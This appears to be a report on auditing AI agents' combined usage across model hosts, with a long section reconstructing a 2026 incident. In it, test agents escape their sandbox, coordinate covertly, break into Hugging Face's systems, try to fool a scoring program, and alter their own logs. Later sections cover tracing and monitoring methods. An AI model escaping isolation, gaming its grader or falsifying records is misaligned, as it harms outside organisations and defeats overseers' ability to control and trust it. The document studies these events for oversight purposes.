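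Regulators monitor the most when they act separately in setting both monitoring and payments, and the firm then diverts less money than it would under one regulator. More monitoring makes diverting money less attractive, and a manager who diverts less can cut costs more easily. The regulators then have to leave the firm less profit in return for meeting its target. When they act separately, each gives this saving extra weight. Because each regulator's monitoring also makes the other's more valuable, the effect outweighs free riding.

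Self-dealing decreases, but uncoordinated regulators set looser cost targets, so the firm works less hard to cut costs and the net saving falls from 0.70 to 0.40. Caro Burnett and Carrasco conclude that full coordination is best wherever two regulators can monitor better than one. Separate monitoring may be useful if full coordination isn't possible.

Their result also applies only to equilibria in which both regulators monitor. If one regulator didn't monitor, the other would recover nothing no matter how hard it worked, so it would have no reason to monitor either.

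This is a serious problem for limits on an AI agent's total usage, because an auditor who is missing one host's figures cannot put an upper bound on that total. A host that expects another to withhold its records therefore has little reason to prepare its own. Two auditors who read the same operator's log are more like the customers in the first example, since each can rely on the other's work.

### When a party gains by passing on what it learned

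In Gailmard's model, a committee can't keep its findings secret. An AI company usually can, so it has to decide whether sharing them is worthwhile. It might sell them. In the earlier example, an audit cost 60 and was worth 50 to each committee. If the committee that paid for the audit could sell the result to the other for 35, it would gain 25 and the buyer would gain 15. The sale depends on secrecy, because a committee that expects to learn the result for free won't pay for it.

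Audit findings are hard to sell because the buyer can't judge a finding before seeing it and no longer needs to buy it afterward. The parties could instead agree before the audit to split its cost, but then the buyer has to trust the seller to do the work properly.

The order in which overseers act can also reduce the incentive to investigate. Caro Burnett and Carrasco describe a 1985 model by Baron in which two regulators set their rules one after the other, and one free rides on information the other obtained.

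Passing on information about a customer can cost a company money even if gathering it was free. Calzolari and Pavan studied this in *On the Optimality of Privacy in Sequential Contracting* (2006), using the case of a customer who buys from one seller and then from another. The following example uses invented figures to show the basic reasoning.

1. A first seller offers a premium plan that is worth 100 euros to heavy users and nothing to light users. Only heavy users buy it.
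2. A second seller's service is worth 100 euros to heavy users and 70 to light users. Half of its potential customers are heavy users. If it can't tell them apart, it charges everyone 70 euros, because a price of 100 would drive away half of them.
3. If the first seller hands over its customer list, the second seller charges the heavy users on it 100 euros. Each of them loses 30 euros.
4. Heavy users who expect this will pay at most 70 euros for the premium plan instead of 100. The first seller loses 30 euros per customer, which is exactly what the second seller gains, so no fee for the list could leave both sellers better off.

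Calzolari and Pavan found that the first seller does best to promise complete privacy if three conditions hold: (1) it has no stake in what the customer buys from the second seller, (2) customers who value the first product highly also tend to value the second highly, and (3) the amount customers buy from the first seller doesn't change how much they want from the second. If any of these conditions fails, the first seller may do better by disclosing some information, even if the second seller pays nothing for it.

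The first of these conditions matters most for model hosts. A host that has already been paid for its tokens generally meets the condition, so it has little to gain by disclosing an operator's usage, and it could lose operators that don't want competitors to know how much they use. A host that is liable for an agent's damage may not meet the condition, and so might share its own figures to slow the agent down elsewhere.

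The third condition may fail too. An operator that buys more tokens from one host often needs fewer from another, because the two hosts' models can do the same work. In that case, under the theory, disclosure can be profitable but isn't guaranteed to be.

A company can also report how much it monitors without disclosing what it found. The second and third arrangements in Khalil and colleagues' model differ in whether the financiers can verify each other's monitoring, and they monitor more when they can. A host could, for example, let an outside auditor confirm how many accounts it had reviewed in a month. This would reveal nothing about any one operator, so customers would have less reason to object. It might discourage free riding among hosts, but it wouldn't help anyone add up an agent's tokens.

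### Assumptions that nobody has tested on AI companies

None of these studies uses data from an AI company. The theoretical papers' results depend on their assumptions, and the congressional survey covers officials' opinions in one country over two years. Nobody has measured whether a host reviews an operator less carefully when it knows that other hosts also serve that operator, or whether hosts investigate less when they expect to receive each other's findings.

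The models also assume that overseers want to know what the agent is doing. The financiers recover money by monitoring, and the committees want a cheaper project. But a model host may earn more when an agent exceeds its limit. If so, it might monitor too little even with no other host to free ride on.

Another assumption is that every principal knows who the others are. The two financiers signed contracts with the same entrepreneur, and the two committees oversee the same agency. But a model host often doesn't know which other companies serve the same agent, so it can't rely on their monitoring or offer to share its own findings with them.

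## Incidents in which the evidence was split between organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. For a week afterwards, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI had the agents' logs but didn't know the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

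OpenAI was the developer, model host and operator of these agents, so it could see about as much of their work as any company can. Hugging Face was in a tool provider's position and saw only what reached its own systems.

### What each company knew in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the test environment to have no open internet access, and it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began getting around the isolation on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

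Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when its automated monitoring detected a pattern of suspicious signals. It cut off the agents' access on July 13. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions, but it couldn't tell which model they ran on or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

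*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later summary of its sources of evidence. The agents had taken over a machine belonging to a customer of an outside cloud provider and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own logs, recovering about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13.

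Other companies held smaller parts of the evidence. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update on July 28 that the agents had used four accounts at four other services during the attack. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems, which the agents had also been attacking. OpenAI says this internal activity did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to connect them with the break-in.

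### How two cancelled credentials connected the inquiries

On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in one of the outside accounts, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. It had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public the next day.

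The credentials linked the two companies' evidence, though neither company had planned this. The link depended on the agents leaving the credentials where OpenAI would find them, and on OpenAI asking Hugging Face about them.

Chocron and colleagues use the incident to illustrate why agents are hard to trace. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. They accept that human attackers are also hard to trace, and that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and legal requests. They worry that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them one by one, and they propose a quicker way to search model hosts' logs.

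### What outside investigators found in OpenAI's records

OpenAI then let outsiders read part of its records. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an internal server meant for software packages. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

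Hugging Face could observe what the agents did to its systems, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, which fitted the five datasets the agents had opened. Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning, and they found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

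The investigators also had to check whether those transcripts were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then drew a random sample of 100 messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

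An auditor of token counts could use a similar check if two records of the same calls existed. The method is limited, however, because both records came from OpenAI and the sample could reveal only activity that had left a message on the main board. Some agents had also exchanged files through outside services. System resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and most actions had no exact timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct them.

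In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent had altered its own records to make it appear that it had run a different command. The investigators found only small experiments of this kind, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. A usage log therefore needs protection from the agent as well as from a dishonest operator or broker. A count that the host makes outside the agent's reach is harder for the agent to falsify, though these agents had also gained control of some of OpenAI's internal systems by July 19.

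The investigators depended on OpenAI for access. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the official start, but nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. Their remit excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's handling of the affair. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted.

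### Warnings that OpenAI had recorded since May

Hugging Face could not identify the agents because it lacked OpenAI's records. OpenAI already had evidence that its agents were escaping their restrictions, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The first clear warning came in May. By May 26, agents in training had found a way around the block on internet access, and at about that time a team at OpenAI saw the forbidden access and the messages between agents. On the same day, other agents doing unrelated work used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this incident to the July attack. Hugging Face's servers must have received the agents' requests, so each company could have held part of the record of this incident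 too.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. The agents had gained administrator access to the server a day earlier and kept it for more than a week.

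On July 4, the agents' activity became so heavy that the server failed. OpenAI investigated the resulting alert, discovered the takeover and shut the server down on July 5. It removed the shared credentials from new work and told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the weakness the agents had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day, agents found another way to leave each other messages and reached the internet again.

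These warnings came before the break-in at Hugging Face, and a stronger response to them might have prevented it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the dates that OpenAI gave in a conference talk on August 5. The table combines these dates with the two companies' accounts. Day counts run from the start of each activity.

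| Activity | Began | First noticed | OpenAI understood what had happened | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training get around the internet block | By May 26 | Around May 26, by a team at OpenAI | The leaders of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages by early July | August 5 (71 days) |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server | June 26 | June 27, by OpenAI's monitoring (1 day) | July 5 (9 days) | August 5 (40 days) |
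| Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | July 11 | By July 13, by Hugging Face (2 days) | July 20 (9 days) | July 16, by Hugging Face (5 days); July 21, by OpenAI (10 days) |

### Why records went unread

Knowledge of the agents' behaviour was also divided inside OpenAI. Staff who train models may see strange behaviour without knowing about a network alert, and security staff may handle the alert without reading what the agents wrote. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had turned to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. The transcripts contained the best evidence for that conclusion.

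Reading the transcripts took about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, which the company provided free of charge. Wijk and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made mistakes that they sometimes didn't notice for a while, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

Automatic safety checks can also hinder an investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial models, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI's investigators had a similar problem until the company turned off the relevant checks for them.

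Many records probably go unread because modern training runs at such a large scale. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and depend on other AI models to monitor them. People may see the scores rise without seeing how the agents got them. OpenAI's technical report states that the checks in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but these checks were not running during the test.

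Sharing records and reading them are therefore separate remedies. If Hugging Face had been able to search OpenAI's logs in July, or ask OpenAI to search them, it might have identified the agents within hours. A similar search would have added little to the June alert, because OpenAI already had the evidence and its staff had linked the activity to the right test. They needed a rule for when to stop the test and someone with the authority to enforce it.

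### Disputed counts of other incidents

A company may also investigate an incident and keep the result to itself. California has accused OpenAI of this in a civil lawsuit. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 of them publicly. These figures come from *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that cites NBC News.

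According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment. These are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests better, restricted network access and increased monitoring.

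According to Financiarul, Fortune counted more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations' systems, including the websites of US government agencies. It isn't clear how this figure relates to California's. Some of OpenAI's 80 incidents may be in Fortune's count, but others may have involved no outside organisation. Adding the two figures could count the same incident twice, as adding an operator's and a host's token counts can count the same tokens twice.

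### An attacker who used two companies' models

The July attack involved many agents but only one company's models. In the earlier break-ins at Mexican government bodies, a lone attacker used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1, which is closer to the problem of an agent whose usage is spread over several hosts. The wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes a campaign of about seven weeks against nine targets. It presents the combination of two AI platforms as a main feature of the case, on the grounds that a breach on this scale would previously have required a team.

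The evidence that the attacker used both platforms came from materials that Gambit Security, a cybersecurity firm, recovered from the attacker. Gambit disclosed the campaign in late February 2026. Dragos, another security firm, helped investigate the part that concerned a water utility.

Auditors cannot count on recovering materials, because an attacker can delete them and an honest operator might keep too few. Recovered materials also do not necessarily show how much the agent consumed.

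### Forbidden actions and exceeded limits

All these cases concern things agents should not have done, such as breaking into other organisations' systems. None of them shows an agent exceeding a total usage limit because its calls were spread over several providers. Such an overrun could go unnoticed because of the way companies keep their records, but these incidents don't prove that one has happened or show how often one might.

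OpenAI has published little about how much compute the agents used. It said in July that its models had spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" on reaching the internet, but gave no figure. Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each, and that OpenAI removed some details about quantity from their report to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the total. OpenAI probably could, because the agents made their model calls on its own systems, so the case doesn't test whether several hosts could combine their figures to find a total.

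Heavy usage exposed the agents once, when they overloaded the package server on July 4. The failure led responders to a takeover that they had not recognised a week earlier, which supports the idea that unusual usage can be a useful warning. But the server failed because all the agents were using it. If they had spread the same activity over several companies' servers, each server might have handled its share.

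A break-in also gives its victim a reason to investigate. Hugging Face searched its logs, rebuilt the affected machines and called in outside specialists because somebody had entered its systems. An agent that uses 115 million tokens under a limit of 100 million may harm nobody except the customer who relied on the limit, and the hosts that served it have little reason to investigate because they have been paid. The time it took to discover these attacks is therefore a poor guide to how long an exceeded limit would stay hidden.

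## Methods for linking and adding up usage records

An auditor checking whether an agent stayed within its total usage limit has to find that agent's records at several companies, each of which holds millions of records about other agents. She then has to add up the usage without missing a call or counting one twice. Computer scientists solved much of this second problem years before today's AI agents existed. Linking the records is harder, because companies that may not know of each other have to label the same agent in the same way.

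### Identifiers for agents

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which show that a request comes from an AI agent and can also show which one. An identifier could be a line in the request's header, the part of a message that software reads before the content. In a summary of the proposal, they suggest that when an agent makes a payment, the company running it could send the bank a unique number for that agent.

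The number can link to an **agent card**, a file with more details. The card could name the user, the developer and the compute provider, list the tools the agent can reach, and state whether a person or another agent started it. These details would help an auditor who doesn't know which companies to ask for records. Chan and colleagues also suggest logging how much computing power an agent has used so far.

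The research agent that used 115 million tokens under a limit of 100 million could be given a number, such as 7305. If the developer, the cloud provider and the third company each store this number with their token counts, the auditor can ask all three for agent 7305's usage. She receives figures of 45, 40 and 30 million and knows that they describe the same agent.

This works only if the number reaches every host. Chan and colleagues expect identifiers to matter most for significant outputs, such as purchases, but counting tokens requires one on every model call, however small. In the example, the number is most likely to be missing from calls to the third company's research assistant, because the agent uses the assistant through the user's account and the operator's software may send only the question.

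Anyone could copy a plain number into a request, so Chan and colleagues expect that identifiers may need cryptographic proof of where an agent came from. Few companies offer such proof. ChatGPT Agent's signature identifies only the product, so it wouldn't separate one customer's usage from another's.

People who run agents on their own machines would have to add the identifiers themselves, and some won't. Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers could require identifiers; for example, a bank could refuse any agent without a valid signature. They also warn that such rules could lock users into agents from approved companies.

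Linking records can also reduce privacy. If a bank, a booking site and a model host all store the same number, they can combine what they know about the person behind the agent. Chan and colleagues therefore propose limiting access to the records. For instance, a regulator might normally see only totals and have to show a compelling need before seeing records that identify a user.

### Trace identifiers passed from call to call

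A trace identifier shows which steps belong to the same task. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of what software does, calls the record of one step a "span". When the travel app starts work on the flight to Lisbon, it creates a random trace identifier and puts it in every span for that booking. Each span also includes the identifier of the span that caused it. If the app calls another program, it can send these identifiers along, and the other program can put them in its own records. An auditor could then collect every span with the same trace identifier and add up the tokens.

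OpenTelemetry has extended its format to AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers steps such as creating an agent. The table lists some of the fields.

| Field | What it records | What an auditor can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the software asked for | Whether a broker sent the call to a cheaper model |
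| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | Tokens the model read | Whether the host counted correctly |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The agent that made the call | Whether the agent has other identifiers elsewhere |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation the call belongs to | Which calls belong together, if the field is empty |

The software records prompts and responses only if someone turns that setting on, so an operator can give an auditor the token counts without the text.

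The chain of records can break at several points. The operator's software writes the span for a model call and takes the token count from the host's response, but the host's own records might not contain the trace identifier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage reports don't break down usage by trace, so the auditor can add up the operator's spans but can't use these reports to check them.

Some spans also lack the identifier that would group them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* only recommends recording the conversation identifier when software has it "readily available", for example because a remote service stores the conversation. For developers who manage the conversation history in their own code, adding the identifier is optional.

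Sub-agents complicate the linking of records even within one operator's software. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that the conventions include a span for creating an agent, mainly for agents on remote services. Such a span would give an operator a record of the sub-agents its own software starts. But linking a sub-agent's later calls to its parent takes more work, as illustrated by a proposal from the developers of Drupal, a program for building websites.

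Drupal's AI software kept caller information in free-form tags, and a contributor had to reconstruct one trail by hand. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* would copy this information into standard fields. It postpones nesting a sub-agent's spans directly under its caller's, because that would change the traces in existing dashboards. Until then, a tool that follows spans from parent to child won't connect the sub-agent's tokens to the agent that started it.

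The trace often stops at the boundary of another company's system. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe that privacy rules and system boundaries often separate an agent's output from its logs and identifiers. They propose a tracing method for cases where the final text is the only evidence left. Such a method might show which agent contributed to a text, but not how many tokens the agent read before writing it.

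Adoption of OpenTelemetry's conventions is uneven. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry still marked its conventions for model calls as "Development". According to Greptime, the recording software for OpenAI's models was the most mature, while volunteers' libraries covered Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. OpenObserve, a company that sells monitoring software, considers the basic fields ready for everyday use but says the conventions for agents and for groups of agents working together are still evolving.

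Even a perfect trace covers only one task. An agent with a monthly limit may produce thousands of traces, so the auditor also needs an agent identifier that appears in all of them.

### Searching a host's logs for planted text

Agent and trace identifiers have to be in place before anything goes wrong, but Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that can find the account behind an agent that has no identifier. It works by placing distinctive content where the agent will read it, then searching the model host's logs for that content.

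Suppose a faulty price-monitoring agent is overwhelming a shop's servers. The shop turns to an authority, which could be a law-enforcement agency, an internet platform's abuse team or another organisation that model hosts have agreed to deal with. The exchange then has four steps.

1. The authority has the shop add a random reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, to the price list that the agent keeps fetching.
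2. It notes when the agent fetches the list. It sends the code and a short period around that time to every host that takes part.
3. Each host searches the text that its models received during that period. The authority sees none of the unrelated text.
4. A host that finds the code identifies the session and the account. It can warn the operator, slow or suspend the agent, or pass the result to the authority.

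The authority can place the code directly if the agent accepts messages or keeps returning to the same address. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the code there. If it guesses wrong, the agent never reads the code and the search finds nothing, but the mistake doesn't implicate anyone else.

In July, Hugging Face's stolen credentials happened to serve as such a marker. The protocol would create one deliberately and give the companies a routine way to search for it.

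Chocron and colleagues tested codes in conversations and in exercises where an agent tries to break into a practice website. The search recovered every code that reached the model. Some codes never reach it, because an agent may summarise a page or convert speech to text first. In such cases, the authority can plant properties of the content instead of an exact string, such as a habit of citing officials or giving very precise figures in a conversation.

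A single such property appears in many conversations, so the authority plants several at once, drawn at random from a list. The host then looks for sessions that contain most of them. The list for conversations has 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. The table shows how well the search worked with five planted properties.

| Material | Properties needed for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items matched by mistake |
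|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Break-in exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Planting nine properties in a conversation and requiring four raised the detection rate to 99.4%.

Even a low error rate can produce many false matches when the host searches many conversations. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches beside the one true match, and the 10.6% rate for web pages would produce about 1,060. The host ranks the candidates by how many planted properties they contain, and Chocron and colleagues intend the list for human review, not as proof. An exact code avoids most of these false matches because a long random string is very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session.

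The test material also differs from real traffic. A language model wrote the conversations. The marked web pages and break-in sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector had more text to analyze, and the researchers didn't control for length. The error rate for break-in sessions comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

The amount of computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active during the period, not on the size of the whole log. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, the time to find an exact code grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching stored tokens took about half as long as searching letters. At that rate, a million sessions would take about 77 times as long as 13,000, although a host could divide the work among many machines. Unless the host reuses stored calculations, searching for properties takes more computation because a small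 classifier has to check every active session.

The search depends on the host's stored logs, so it can't cover calls made under zero data retention or agents whose operators run the model themselves.

An auditor of total usage could use the protocol to find a host that she didn't know about. She could put a code in a document that the research agent has to read. If the agent passed the paragraph containing the code to the third company's assistant, a search there would uncover the account, which neither the developer nor the cloud provider could have told her about. She could then ask for its token count. But the search finds only sessions that received the code, so the 30 million tokens would stay hidden if the agent sent the assistant a question that didn't contain it.

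### A running count across three hosts

Once the hosts can recognise an agent, they can report its usage to a common centre without having to report every call. For example, if three hosts serve an agent with a limit of 100 million tokens, each could send a short message whenever the agent uses another 3.33 million tokens on that host.

Each host always has fewer than 3.33 million unreported tokens, so the centre's figure is less than 10 million below the true total. The centre receives at most 30 messages before the agent reaches its limit, because 30 reports of 3.33 million make 100 million.

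To keep the agent within its limit, the centre should order the hosts to refuse further calls once it receives the 27th message, when the reports add up to 90 million tokens. The agent has then used at least 90 million tokens but less than 100 million. If the centre waited for the 30th message, the true total could be almost 110 million. The centre also needs some margin for answers that the models are still writing when the order arrives.

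The research agent that used 115 million tokens would have triggered the alarm before it exceeded its limit. A compliant agent that used 45, 20 and 15 million tokens at the three hosts would have produced 13, 6 and 4 reports, or 23 in total, and could have continued. Equal local caps of 33.3 million would have stopped that agent at the first host, whereas the centre in effect lets an agent use at one host the allowance it has not used at the others.

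The same reasoning works for any number of hosts. If k hosts share a limit τ and the centre may be wrong by up to a fraction ε of the limit, each host reports after every ετ/k tokens. The centre then receives at most k/ε messages. Here k is 3 and ε is 0.1, so the maximum is 30.

With an error of 10 million tokens, the centre may still stop an agent at 90 million even though the 95 million it needs is within its limit. Reducing the error to 100,000 tokens would prevent most such mistakes, but would require up to 3,000 messages.

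### Smaller errors with fewer messages

The centre can get the smaller error with far fewer reports if the hosts report usage in large amounts at first and in smaller ones as the agent approaches its limit. Cormode (2012) explains this method in *Continuous Distributed Monitoring*, with examples such as counting vehicles that pass different sensors. For three hosts and a limit of 100 million tokens, it works as follows.

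1. Each host reports after every 16.67 million tokens. Three reports account for 50 million, which leaves 50 million.
2. The centre tells the hosts to halve the amount, so each now reports after every 8.33 million. Three more reports account for another 25 million.
3. The hosts halve the amount again to 4.17 million, and three reports account for 12.5 million.
4. They halve it once more to 2.08 million. After three reports, the centre knows of 93.75 million tokens and raises the alarm.

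A host carries any unreported tokens over to the next round. After the last report, each of the three hosts has less than 2.08 million unreported tokens, or less than 6.25 million in total, so the agent is still below 100 million. It doesn't matter which hosts send the reports. If the agent used only one host, that host would send all three reports in each round.

Each further round halves the remaining uncertainty. The table compares this method with fixed-size reports. The figures for the shrinking reports include the notices the centre sends to the hosts between rounds.

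| Permitted error | Messages with fixed reports | Messages with shrinking reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | up to 30 | 21 |
| 1 million tokens | up to 300 | 39 |
| 100,000 tokens | up to 3,000 | 57 |

*Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) gives the general result. The centre must raise an alarm once the total reaches τ, must stay silent while the total is at most (1 − ε)τ, and may do either in between. The paper proves that communication need only grow in proportion to k log(1/ε), whereas fixed reports need k/ε messages. It also proves that no deterministic method can do much better, since communication must grow at least as fast as k log(1/(εk)).

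In another method from the paper, each site reports with probability 1/k after a set amount of usage, and the centre estimates the total from the number of reports it receives. The amount of communication grows with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of sites, but the alarm has a small chance of coming too early or too late. This method would be wasteful for three hosts but could help if thousands of sub-agents each had their own meter.

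Cormode wrote in 2012 that the theory was well ahead of its use in practice. But for a single agent, even 3,000 short messages a month would be very little data compared with the millions of tokens the hosts process, so the amount of communication is not a serious obstacle to a total limit.

These methods assume that token counts only increase and that the total is their sum. Both assumptions hold for a monthly limit. A limit on usage over the past 30 days is harder to apply, because old usage drops out of the total each day. The hosts must also agree on a common unit before they start, or the centre will add tokens of different sizes.

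Cormode and colleagues assume that exactly one site sees each item, so the centre would count a call twice if both a broker and the host behind it reported that call. One remedy is a rule that only the company whose machines run the model may report calls. The broker would then have to pass the agent's identifier on to that company.

Alternatively, both companies could report each call with a shared call number, and the centre could ignore repeats. This loses much of the reduction in communication. *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2011) proves that when several sites may have seen the same item, the communication needed to estimate the number of different items grows with k/ε². With three hosts and an error of 10%, k/ε² is 300, while k log(1/ε) is about 10. These figures show how fast communication grows, not the exact number of messages. A centre that needed an exact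 total could collect a list of call numbers and token counts, which is a lot of data but far less than the text of the calls.

### Adding figures without revealing them

With either kind of report, the centre learns how much each host sells to the operator. Hosts may refuse to disclose this, especially if the centre has links to their competitors. **Secure aggregation** lets the centre learn the total without seeing the separate figures. Each host hides its figure by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum.

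The research agent used 45, 40 and 30 million tokens on its three hosts. Each pair of hosts secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 999, which one host adds to its usage figure and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose the developer and the cloud provider choose 612, the cloud provider and the third company choose 275, and the developer and the third company choose 908. All the hosts calculate in millions and keep only the last three digits. If a result is negative, they add 1,000 until it no longer is.

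| Host | True figure | Calculation | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 45 | 45 + 612 + 908 = 1,565 | 565 |
| Cloud provider | 40 | 40 − 612 + 275 = −297 | 703 |
| Third company | 30 | 30 − 275 − 908 = −1,153 | 847 |

The centre adds 565, 703 and 847 to get 2,115, then keeps the last three digits, which give the true total of 115 million. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out. The centre learns nothing about the cloud provider's 40 million from 703, because any other figure could have produced 703 with a different random mask.

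The protection is limited when there are only three hosts. If the developer and the cloud provider share their figures and learn the total, they can subtract their combined 85 million tokens from the total of 115 million and find that the third company sold 30 million. Even if they don't share, the developer can work out from the total that the other two sold 70 million between them.

Every host also has to answer. If the third company sent nothing, the centre would add 565 and 703 and get 268, a meaningless total because two of the masks wouldn't have cancelled. The other hosts would have to reveal the masks they shared with the missing company or start again without it.

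Secure aggregation also works poorly with reports that hosts send only when usage has grown. If the developer sends a message after every 3.33 million tokens, the timing reveals how fast it is selling them. To hide this, all three hosts have to report on a fixed schedule with fresh masks each time, even when the agent has used nothing. Hourly reporting would take 2,160 messages over 30 days, and the centre would learn of a sudden jump in usage only at the end of the hour.

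The masks don't remove double counting. If a broker and the developer behind it both report the same 40 million tokens, the masks still cancel and the centre gets 155 million instead of 115 million. The masks also make the error harder to find, because the centre can't compare the two companies' entries.

The masks also do not detect false reports. If the cloud provider claims 10 million tokens instead of 40 million, it sends 673 instead of 703. Both numbers look random, so the centre has no reason to question the report. It adds 565, 673 and 847 to get 2,085, concludes that the agent used 85 million tokens and finds no breach. Cryptographers can add a proof that a hidden number lies within an allowed range, but that would not expose this false report, because 10 million is as plausible as 40 million.

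### Signed records and trusted meters

Signatures can make false reports riskier. A host could sign a record of every call, listing the agent's identifier, the number of tokens, the time and a serial number. The host couldn't later deny the record or change it without breaking the signature. An auditor could detect missing records from gaps in the serial numbers, and duplicates from repeated numbers. But the signature only proves which company made the record, and the token count in it could still be wrong.

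A useful safeguard would be to base the operator's bill on the same signed records as the report to the centre. At 2 euros per million tokens, a cloud provider that recorded 10 million tokens instead of 40 million could charge the operator only 20 euros instead of 80. The provider would then lose money by understating the agent's usage, unless the operator secretly paid the difference.

If the operator keeps a signed receipt for every call, an auditor can also pick some at random and check whether the host included them in its total. If the host left out a tenth of the calls, a sample of 20 receipts would include none of the omitted calls about 12% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 0.5% of the time. The check fails if the operator hides the receipts for those calls, as the TokenProv tests showed for colluding parties. An operator that has promised to respect a limit has a reason to hide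 them, so the user or an independent auditor should also receive copies.

Trusted hardware could make the count more reliable. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter, and sign a statement of which program is running there. If a host's token meter ran in such an area, an auditor could check that it was the agreed program. To report 10 million tokens instead of 40 million, the host would have to bypass the meter or break the hardware's protection. The meter could also add the masks before the figure left the machine, so the centre would get a reliable sum without seeing individual figures.

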